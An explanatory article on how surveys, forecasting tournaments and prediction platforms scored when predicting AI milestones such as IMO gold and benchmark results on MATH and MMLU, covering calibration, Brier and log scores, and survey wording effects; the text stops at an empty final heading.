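# How AI forecasters have handled outcomes their own community considered implausible

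## What counts as an implausible outcome, and how is a forecast scored?

AI forecasting assigns dates and probabilities to what artificial intelligence will be able to do and what will follow from it. For decades, most predictions were informal remarks with vague targets. Surveys, tournaments and online platforms have since recorded forecasts in writing, and enough of their questions now have answers to check how accurate those forecasts were. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. In 2022, superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

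A forecast of 2.3% means that such an event should happen about once in 43 tries, so the medal alone does not show that anyone made a mistake. To tell a bad forecast from an unlucky one, a reader has to know what question the forecasters answered and how their other forecasts turned out.

### Four kinds of forecaster

Researchers' forecasts are recorded mostly in surveys. The research project AI Impacts has run the longest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone they saw. Half of them saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the years. The other half saw fixed dates, usually 10, 20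 and 50 years ahead, and filled in the probabilities. This difference in wording doubled the expected wait on the largest question, which was when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who filled in years put even odds on this happening within 17 years, while those who filled in probabilities put even odds on it within 34 years. Nobody knows which wording gives the more accurate answer, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

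Superforecasters appear mainly in the work of the Forecasting Research Institute. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for four months in 2022. The domain experts were chosen for their knowledge of a subject such as AI or pandemics, regardless of their forecasting record. Participants forecast probabilities, dates and quantities, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another. They could not change their forecasts after 31 October 2022, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

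On platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. AI systems now trade in these markets too, as Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On platforms and markets alike, forecasters give a number for a question that has a written rule for settling it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a drawback of this precision in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable work as well as people can, has no clean test, so platforms have to substitute narrower targets, which tend to be reached sooner.

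Leaders of AI companies make their forecasts in interviews and essays rather than in questionnaires, and they name a capability and a year, often without a probability. Sarma and colleagues note that, as of early 2026, some of these leaders expected AGI within one to four years. Such a statement can turn out true or false, but to score it with a formula, someone must first add a probability and a test for whether it came true, which leaves plenty of room to argue about what the speaker meant.

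### Improbable, unsaid or unasked

An outcome is *implausible* if a group of forecasters gave it a probability under 10% before anyone knew the answer, or if the group's median date for it was many years too late. The evidence is a dated numerical forecast. IMO gold qualifies for both groups in the XPT, since even the domain experts gave it only 8.6%. An AI solution to one of the great open problems in mathematics also qualifies, because researchers' combined forecast in 2023 gave it even odds of happening within 27 years. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward, in September 2026, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

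People can also hold beliefs they don't voice. Speakers may treat an outcome as absurd in talks and interviews while many in the audience privately think it fairly likely. This shows up as a gap between people's questionnaire answers and what they or their colleagues say in public at the same date. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives an example. Commentators had often assumed that nobody working in AI worried about it causing human extinction, but the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a comparable outcome. The median was the same among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject.

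That finding shows a belief that public discussion had missed. It does not show that researchers were hiding anything, since perhaps nobody had asked them. To establish concealment, we would want to compare the same people's public and private answers, or at least have their guesses about what their colleagues think. Grace and colleagues did ask 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at everything. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". If many of the people who consider themselves outliers gave answers near the middle, researchers are misjudging what others in their field believe.

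Some outcomes have no probability to score because nobody wrote a question about them. Evidence that forecasters overlooked such an outcome would be a dated list of questions that omits it, such as the XPT's 172 questions or the 39 tasks in the 2023 ESPAI, together with a search of what people in the field were writing at the time. The omission alone is weak evidence. A platform may lack a question because nobody could write a rule to settle it, or because the answer seemed too obvious. A person also has to think of an outcome to notice that it is missing, so in practice an investigator can only save the lists and compare them with events later.

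An *unthinkable outcome* is one that people in the field ridiculed, avoided discussing or never wrote a question about, whatever probability they privately gave it. IMO gold was implausible but not unthinkable, because the XPT had a question on it, traders had a market on it, and Google DeepMind had announced a silver-medal result the year before.

### Medians, intervals and resolution

A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen has a spread of dates in mind. The *median* is the date by which they give it a 50% chance of having happened. The *quartiles* are the dates by which they give it a 25% and a 75% chance, and the interval between them should contain the true date half the time. In late 2024, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* showed these figures for 15 forecasters. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind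 of system behind chatbots.) They put the lower quartile at June 2025, the median at November 2025 and the upper quartile at August 2026. The middle half of the forecast spanned 14 months, but there was a long tail, with 7.1% on dates after January 2030.

A group's median forecast is usually the middle answer when the individual forecasts are put in order. The ESPAI instead fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through each respondent's three points, which gives each person a probability for every future year. It then averages the curves and takes as its median the year in which the average reaches 50%. The range around that date combines each person's own doubt with the disagreement between people.

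*Resolution* means settling a question by a stated rule. One market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, required a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems under the same time limits as the human contestants, with reliable reports of it within a month of the contest. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42 within the 4.5-hour limit, and that the contest's coordinators graded its proofs. That result meets the rule. The company's 2024 systems needed two to three days of computing, so they would have failed it even with a gold score. The Metaculus question had almost the same wording but required a publicly available model, and in July 2025 the company had not yet released the one that won.

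A *miss* is a resolved question whose outcome the forecaster gave under 10%, or whose answer fell outside the forecaster's stated interval. The miss rate is the share of resolved questions that are misses. Even a good forecaster should miss half the time with an interval between the quartiles, and one time in five with an interval from the 10% date to the 90% date. Without comparing the miss rate with these expected rates, a reader can mistake well-calibrated intervals for failures.

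### Calibration and the two scores

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 10%, the event happens about one time in ten. Checking this takes many questions, and calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. If a third of a tournament's questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who knows this and answers 33% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the answers don't show which questions are more likely to resolve "yes". These forecasts lack sharpness, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, define as the concentration of a forecast. Scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness.

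The *Brier score* of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. On two rounds of ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, the superforecaster median was 0.111, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

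The Brier score is a *proper* rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Take someone who believes the chance is p but states q. Their expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the term p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Raising q above p to sound bold, or lowering it below p to sound sober, therefore worsens the expected score.

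The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a lower score is better. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A forecaster who gave 50% scores one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. For IMO gold, the superforecasters score −log₂(0.023), or about 5.4 bits, and the domain experts score −log₂(0.086), or about 3.5 bits.

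| Probability stated | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens (bits) | Log score if it does not (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 | 0.13 |
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10.0 | 0.001 |

Both Brier scores for the medal are very poor and close together, and a forecast of 0.1% would have scored only slightly worse. The log score keeps getting worse as the forecast probability approaches zero, and it is infinite for anyone who said "never". It is therefore better for scoring outcomes that people had almost ruled out, but it is harsh, because one careless forecast of zero for an event that happens outweighs any number of good forecasts.

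Each time an unlikely event doesn't occur, the forecaster who said 2.3% loses about 0.1 bit less than the one who said 8.6%. Over many such questions, 2.3% gives the better log score only if fewer than about one in 21 of the events occur.

### How much a surprise proves

The domain experts gave the medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who had thought the two numbers equally likely to be right should now favour the experts' number by 3.7 to 1. Those odds are useful evidence, but far from conclusive.

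Asking more questions makes it easier to judge a panel's forecasts, but luck can still affect the result. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance to each of ten independent outcomes, and all of those probabilities are correct. At least one outcome will still happen 65% of the time, and three or more will happen about 7% of the time. Three surprises in ten are therefore some evidence against the panel's forecasts, though the panel could just have been unlucky.

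But AI milestones are not independent. Cheaper computing or a better training method can raise results in mathematics, programming and reading at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress is fast, which gives each of the ten milestones a 40% chance, and an 80% chance that it is slow, which gives each a 2.5% chance. Every milestone still has a 10% chance overall (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025), so a panel that gives each one 10% is still right. Yet three or more come true about 17% of the time, and five or more come true about once in 14 tries, compared with once in 600 if the milestones were independent. Several surprises with a single cause are therefore much weaker evidence against the panel than the same number of independent surprises.

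There are signs of this in the record. Todd, who writes about AI timelines, attributes much of the error in his slow forecasts to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, so his numbers came out low together. In the XPT, forecasters underestimated AI on all four benchmarks (fixed tests for AI systems) that had come due, but overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. The shared cause can also be the forecasters' own circumstances. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories have social networks and incentives in common, which can make their errors correlated.

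### Hindsight and selection

After people learn how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described this *hindsight bias* in 1975 and also called it "creeping determinism". *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) sets out the usual test for it. People estimate the chance of each possible outcome, learn which one happened, and estimate again. They show the bias if they now rate the actual outcome as more likely. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that the bias also harms later forecasts, because people who find the past predictable grow overconfident about their next one.

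*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding bias triggers in news, lists phrases that signal hindsight bias, such as "it was inevitable" and "anyone could have seen this coming". It sensibly allows a writer to conclude in hindsight that the critics were right, as long as the account acknowledges the uncertainty at the time. For AI forecasts, the best protection against this bias is a numerical forecast recorded before the event.

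Even when forecasts are recorded as numbers, selecting which ones to score based on their outcomes can make a worse forecaster look better. Lerch and colleagues show this with a simulation of 10,000 cases. One forecaster makes the best possible prediction of a quantity that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An "extremist" adds 2.5 to that prediction every time. Over all cases, the average error is 0.64 for the good forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist does better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the good forecaster. This happens because very large outcomes are disproportionately those that chance pushed above any sensible forecast.

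*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives a more everyday example, from sales. A realistic forecast of average sales is above zero, so it will always be too high for items that sold nothing on a given day. The remedy is to group cases by what the forecasters predicted and then look at what happened.

The surprises that people remember are a sample chosen by outcome, so a list of famous shocks makes AI forecasters look timid. They look reckless on the website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which instead collects what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026, four of its five settled entries had failed, including a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only success was a prediction of IMO gold, an event that counts as a miss for the superforecasters.

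A fairer sample includes every question from a list written in advance, whatever the result. The XPT comes close. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 are not a random sample of the 172, because they are the short-term questions, and the questions about later decades remain open.

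## What did surveys of AI researchers get wrong?

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers to predict when AI would be able to do each of a list of fairly concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and when human-level AI would arrive. Because AI Impacts chose the tasks in advance, they are a fair sample for counting the researchers' errors. The 2016 respondents were roughly right about how many of the tasks AI would manage by early 2023, but often wrong about which ones. In 2022 a mostly new group answered the same questions and did much worse, predicting that some tasks AI could already do were still years away.

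### Polls before 2016

Earlier polls mainly asked when machines would reach human-level intelligence. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when a machine would show adult human intelligence, and most answers were split about evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. At AI@50, a 2006 conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that named the field, 41% of voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent saw a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

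*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 such surveys since 1972, and in every one the combined forecast was for a date after 2030. Anyone in Michie's sample who said 20 years was wrong, but most of the other forecasts cannot be scored yet because their dates have not arrived.

### Four rounds of one survey

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) kept the question about the distant future and added questions about the nearer future. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from leading AI venues, which were NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022 and six venues in 2023. It asks about human-level AI in two ways, defined in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* arrives when, for every occupation,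 someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave each item a 50% chance. The 2016 forecasts come from Alexander's *Asterisk* magazine article *Through a Glass Darkly*, and the later ones come from Grace and colleagues.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
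|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published it in September 2026, when the opinions were already 21 months old.

With response rates this low, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. AI Impacts tried to limit the problem by obscuring the topic in its invitations, paying participants and sending many reminders. In 2023 it found that most groups replied at similar rates. A comparable 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had a 20% response rate. The researchers who replied had less-cited work than those who didn't and were more likely to work at universities. That could matter because researchers inside companies may have known more about what the next models would do. Respondents who had taken their first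 degree in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America, so the median can shift because different people reply, even if no one's views change.

The forecast dates for single tasks are noisier than the headline dates because AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023, 5% was about 139 people, but 5% of the 2016 sample would be only 18.

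### From three numbers to one date

The gamma curve that the analysts fit to each respondent's three answers has the formula

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where F(t) is the chance that the milestone arrives within t years of the survey. The shape k controls how the curve bends, the scale θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) is the constant that makes it level off at 1. A computer adjusts k and θ until the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers are as small as possible.

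A curve showing probability over time is fairer than a single deadline to a forecaster who was nearly right. Zhang and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a high probability that an event will happen by 7 July, but it happens on 14 July. The forecast scores badly on a yes-or-no question, while a full curve shows how close it was. However, a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks the milestone may never arrive.

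The ESPAI averages these curves, whereas Zhang and colleagues draw a single curve from the median k and the median θ. Suppose three respondents all have k = 1, which reduces the formula to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ), and their even-odds dates are 10, 30 and 200 years away. Averaging their probabilities gives even odds at about 31 years and a 90% chance at about 348 years, because the respondent with the 200-year date holds the average down. Using the median parameters gives almost the same even-odds date, 30 years, but puts the 90% date at about 100 years, roughly 250 years earlier.

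Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2019 data, where the median date barely depended on the method but the averaged curve was flatter. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) similarly concluded that the results of the 2023 round depend much more on how the forecasts are pooled than on which curve is fitted. His combined result gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a 55-year spread that is lost when a headline gives only "2047".

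### What wording does to the answer

Researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was worded. In 2016, respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing said in 40 years, but those asked for its probability in 40 years said 30%. Similarly, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of producing a song good enough for the US Top 40 within ten years when asked for a year, but a 27.5% chance when asked for a probability. Zhang and colleagues found the effect again in 2019. After adjusting for respondents' backgrounds, those asked for years gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for probabilities. AI Impacts assigns the wording at random, so the difference cannot come from asking different kinds of people. The effect varied by task, however. In a check of ten tasks from the 2016 list, asking for probabilities led to a later date for five, the same date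 for three and an earlier one for two.

The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger still. Respondents expected full automation of labour to come after high-level machine intelligence, by 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. But because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so full automation should come no later.

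Sarma and colleagues say the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have read the question that way, but the definition only requires that someone *could* build the machines. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may have imagined people barring AI from at least one job, but this also doesn't fit the definition. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, and that it looks like a framing effect if the two questions describe the same event.

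Alexander's simpler explanation is that most respondents had no settled view and made up a number on the spot. Many worked on computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered the question in these terms. The order of the questions could also have contributed, since the question on full automation followed a list of particular occupations. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Whatever the cause, the gap is at least five times the much-discussed 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

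### Scoring the 2016 list

In the year after ChatGPT came out, Alexander went through the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and judged when, if ever, AI had first done each one. His verdict on the researchers was "just right". Six tasks had arrived clearly earlier than the median forecast, five had arrived within about a year of it, six were late or still missing, and 15 were not yet due. Only one task fell outside the range between respondents' 10% and 90% dates. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and it had not.

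The table shows ten of the tasks, with the median dates from both rounds.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | First done, in Alexander's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
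| Give good answers to questions with no agreed answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not yet |

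A separate scoring from February 2023 reached much the same conclusion. It counted ten tasks as done, against about nine expected, and differed from Alexander's list only in rejecting the school essay. The median forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for saying 50% to everything. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about the order in which tasks would be achieved, though this comparison rests on a single random shuffle.

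There are several reasons to doubt "just right". The intervals have a good record mostly because they were scored early. By the start of 2023, only three of the 32 tasks had reached the date by which respondents were 90% sure AI could do them, and AI had still failed at one of these, Angry Birds. One failure in three is a much weaker record than one in 32. The scoring also stopped before the median dates for 15 of the tasks, which fell in 2026. The forecasts have fared differently since then, most obviously the one for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, which the 2016 respondents expected in 2066. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

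Deciding whether AI has done a task also takes judgement. The sorting-program task describes a system that gets only a definition of a sorted list and some examples. Language models have seen many sorting programs in training, so a strict judge might not count them. Alexander treats transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from video as done when he scores the 2016 forecasts, but as not done when he scores the 2022 forecasts. If he had left them out the first time, he would have counted four early and six late instead of six early and six late.

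The milestones counted as late are just as uncertain. AI Impacts asked when a task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody seems to have put serious effort into Angry Birds after 2016. If a leading laboratory could have won at it, the scorers marked a correct forecast as wrong. Counting such games as feasible would reverse the overall result, suggesting that the researchers expected slower progress than actually occurred.

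Both scorings also include only the respondents who answered with years. The other wording of the question tended to produce later dates, so scoring all respondents would probably show that they expected slower progress.

Even if every judgement is correct, an accurate total is weak evidence that the individual forecasts were accurate. A panel's expected number of successes is the sum of its probabilities. If it gives each of ten tasks a 30% chance and three happen, the total is right whichever three they are. In the 2016 list, errors in different subjects cancelled out. AI wrote code, answered questions and explained itself four or five years earlier than forecast, while laundry folding and several games fell behind the forecasts. Someone using the list to plan would have prepared for laundry-folding robots well before AI that writes code.

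### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts asked about the same list of tasks again in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and almost entirely new respondents. Alexander found that AI had achieved nine of the tasks by the time he was writing, all earlier than the median forecast. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance that this would happen so early, so those eight are misses by the definition used here.

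Three of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. An AI called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, yet the median forecast in the 2022 survey for an AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Respondents predicted 2025 for writing simple Python code and for sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, but Alexander dates both to 2021.

Confusion about finished tasks cannot be the whole explanation for the researchers' errors. A respondent who sees a finished task on a list of future milestones might reasonably read it as something harder, but the researchers also misjudged tasks that AI had not yet done. Alexander points to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey closed. He reports that judges credited it with five further tasks, none of which AI had done while the survey was open. The researchers had expected those tasks to take four,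 five, five, nine and ten years, treating them much like any other hard problem.

Some of the contrast with 2016 comes from timing. The earliest median date in the 2022 list was 2024, so no task could have been late by 2023, and the count of nine early and none late was bound to be lopsided. A fairer test uses the 29 tasks that AI had not yet done. If the respondents were well calibrated, about three of those would ever be done before their 10% dates, but at least five were done within months. One product was responsible for most of them, so this is closer to one large miss than to five separate ones.

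Researchers also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. Alexander puts the correlation between the order in which they expected AI to master the tasks and the actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. One reason is that many tasks had the same median date, so the forecasts did not rank them against each other. In 2022, 16 of the 32 medians were exactly five years ahead, at 2027, and another six were exactly ten years ahead. In 2016, 15 were exactly ten years ahead. People like round numbers, and the median of many round answers is usually round too.

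### How the dates moved

Over the six years, Alexander found, the researchers' dates slipped by a median of three years. The dates should have stayed roughly the same if the researchers had learned nothing relevant in that time, and slipped by six years if they were just naming a distance that sounded sensible. He concluded that they were about halfway between the two. He compares this to "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to fall about 30 years after they are made. On his account, respondents pick a number of years that conveys "hard but not impossible", and they pick the same number whatever the year.

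Forecasts for individual tasks shifted less evenly than that average suggests. All nine tasks that the 2016 group had expected by 2022 were pushed back, by four to eight years. Some delay was unavoidable for the tasks AI still could not do, since a missed date has to move. The four most distant tasks all moved closer, by four to 29 years. Eight of the 15 tasks dated to 2026 moved to 2027, cutting the expected wait from ten years to five. Researchers do seem to have noticed that AI was progressing and shortened their longest forecasts, but they were much less willing to predict that something would happen almost at once.

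These comparisons involve different people, because only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016. Zhang and colleagues questioned 49 of the original respondents again in 2019. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant with so few people. New respondents in the same study gave a median of 2060 for machines that can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. That is an easier target than doing *every* task, for which the 2016 group's date, processed in the same way, was 2058. Meanwhile the date for AI writing a bestseller moved 25 years earlier, from 2059 to 2034, although the dates for human-level AI had not moved earlier. (The 2016 figure is 13 years later than Alexander's for the same survey, because Zhang and colleagues processed the answers differently.)

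The big revision came in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but it then moved 13 years earlier. The date for full automation of labour had moved 26 years later over the same period, and in 2023 it moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts had widened the survey from two venues to six, which may explain part of the change. But the questions were nearly identical, and the release of ChatGPT, which anyone could try, seems the likelier cause. Respondents in 2023 also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model by itself.

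Not every forecast on the list moved earlier. In December 2024, the median date by which respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem was about 2054, roughly four years later than in the 2023 round. AI appears to have solved one in the month that AI Impacts published the answers.

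## How far off were the forecasting tournaments of 2021 and 2022?

In August 2021, forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind expected the best AI system to score 12.7% on a benchmark of competition mathematics by June 2022. The best score was 50.3%. Unlike the researchers who answered surveys, these forecasters were paid for accurate predictions and gave a full spread of probabilities, so we can work out how unlikely they thought the result was.

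### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the contest. Forecasters predicted the highest score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The mathematics benchmark, MATH, came from Steinhardt's own research group. It consists of problems from contests for the best US high-school students, and the solver must produce the answer instead of choosing it from a list. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. A second benchmark, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and a benchmark based on the CIFAR-10 image collection tests whether a system can still classify pictures altered to fool it.

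The prizes were small. Each benchmark had $5,000 for all four years, or about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 participants, and most of that money was for the later years. The 2022 questions, including two about computing power, shared $3,000, or roughly $8 per person per question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score | Inside the forecasters' 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
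| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered CIFAR-10 images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The MATH result fell far outside the forecast interval. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score even 20%. They forecast 21%, 31% and 52% for the following three years, so AI reached roughly the level they expected for 2025 in 2022. But they overestimated progress on the altered images.

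A well-calibrated crowd giving 90% intervals on four independent questions would miss two or more about 5% of the time. MATH and MMLU were not independent, since better language models raise the scores on both, so two misses count less against the forecasts than they would if the questions were independent. The size of the miss on MATH is better evidence against the forecasts than the number of misses.

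The timing was also unlucky. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*), so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had published a day later. The forecasters' original 21% forecast for June 2023 would still have been too low, because the best score by then was 69.6%.

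### Surprising progress or poor forecasters?

Steinhardt considered whether the contest had attracted careless or unskilled people. The pay was low, and most of the participants' experience was probably in geopolitics. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a forecast could be on some questions, which forced people to express more certainty than they had.

He had two comparisons that suggested otherwise, one of them with Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had published his own entries in the contest. Lifland called his MATH prediction "quite poor". He thought it 90% likely that, even with a better interface, the actual score would have been above his 95th percentile, the level he gave the score only a 5% chance of exceeding. The interface is a more plausible explanation for his MMLU miss, since Lifland put a 40% chance on its limit having pushed the result outside his 90% interval.

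The other comparison was with Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Steinhardt had paid it about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, using software without the limit on width. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group gave AI only about a 25% chance of beating it by 2026. This is good evidence that higher pay and more skill would not have prevented the miss on MATH.

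Knowing the field didn't help much either. Steinhardt had found the crowd's forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high, and he believed that most machine-learning researchers expected even slower progress than he did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. One of his doctoral students predicted 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. That month the former student, by then a researcher at OpenAI, announced that the company's model had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement, in which he recalled his forecast.

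Steinhardt concluded that the progress really was surprising, but it may still have been possible to forecast it better. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by mid-2021, so the low scores were weak evidence of what a serious effort might achieve. A jump also had a precedent in LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A reader of Steinhardt's results who raised this example admitted to the benefit of hindsight, but argued that even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance. The forecasters could reasonably have kept 12.7% as their central estimate, but they were wrong to give a jump almost no probability.

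### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt's group spent a meeting predicting the next year's scores, and he published the results with his reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. These forecasts were much better. The MATH score of 69.6% was at his 41st percentile, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did.

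Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's post before their questions closed. The MATH score fell within their range, but the MMLU score was again far outside it. In July their median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%, which Steinhardt said looked too low because combining two existing models would probably give 74.2%.

Even good forecasts depended on the exact rules. MATH's rules did not allow a calculator, but by August 2023 GPT-4 had scored 84.3% with a tool that let it run code. Another technique would have added about ten points to the June score, but it used training data that the rules excluded. Under looser rules, Steinhardt's slight overestimate might well have been an underestimate.

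Sarma and colleagues take the second year as a sign that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated while superforecasters went on underestimating AI. The evidence for this is thin. Steinhardt was one researcher forecasting two benchmarks, and he notes that experts who bother to register a forecast are more likely to be right than those who don't. He had based his low opinion of experts in the first year on hallway conversations, which take less thought than a written forecast. Sarma and colleagues and Planned Obsolescence also call the Hypermind crowd superforecasters, which is misleading because anyone could sign up. One person who entered both this contest and the XPT thought the Hypermind participants were less informed and that the site's chart of current scores lowered their forecasts.

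The same participant had skipped the XPT's MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. People with access to unreleased models therefore already knew some of what surprised forecasters. A contest loses some of its best information when such people sit out, whether because they are asked to or because of confidentiality.

### What the XPT participants expected of AI

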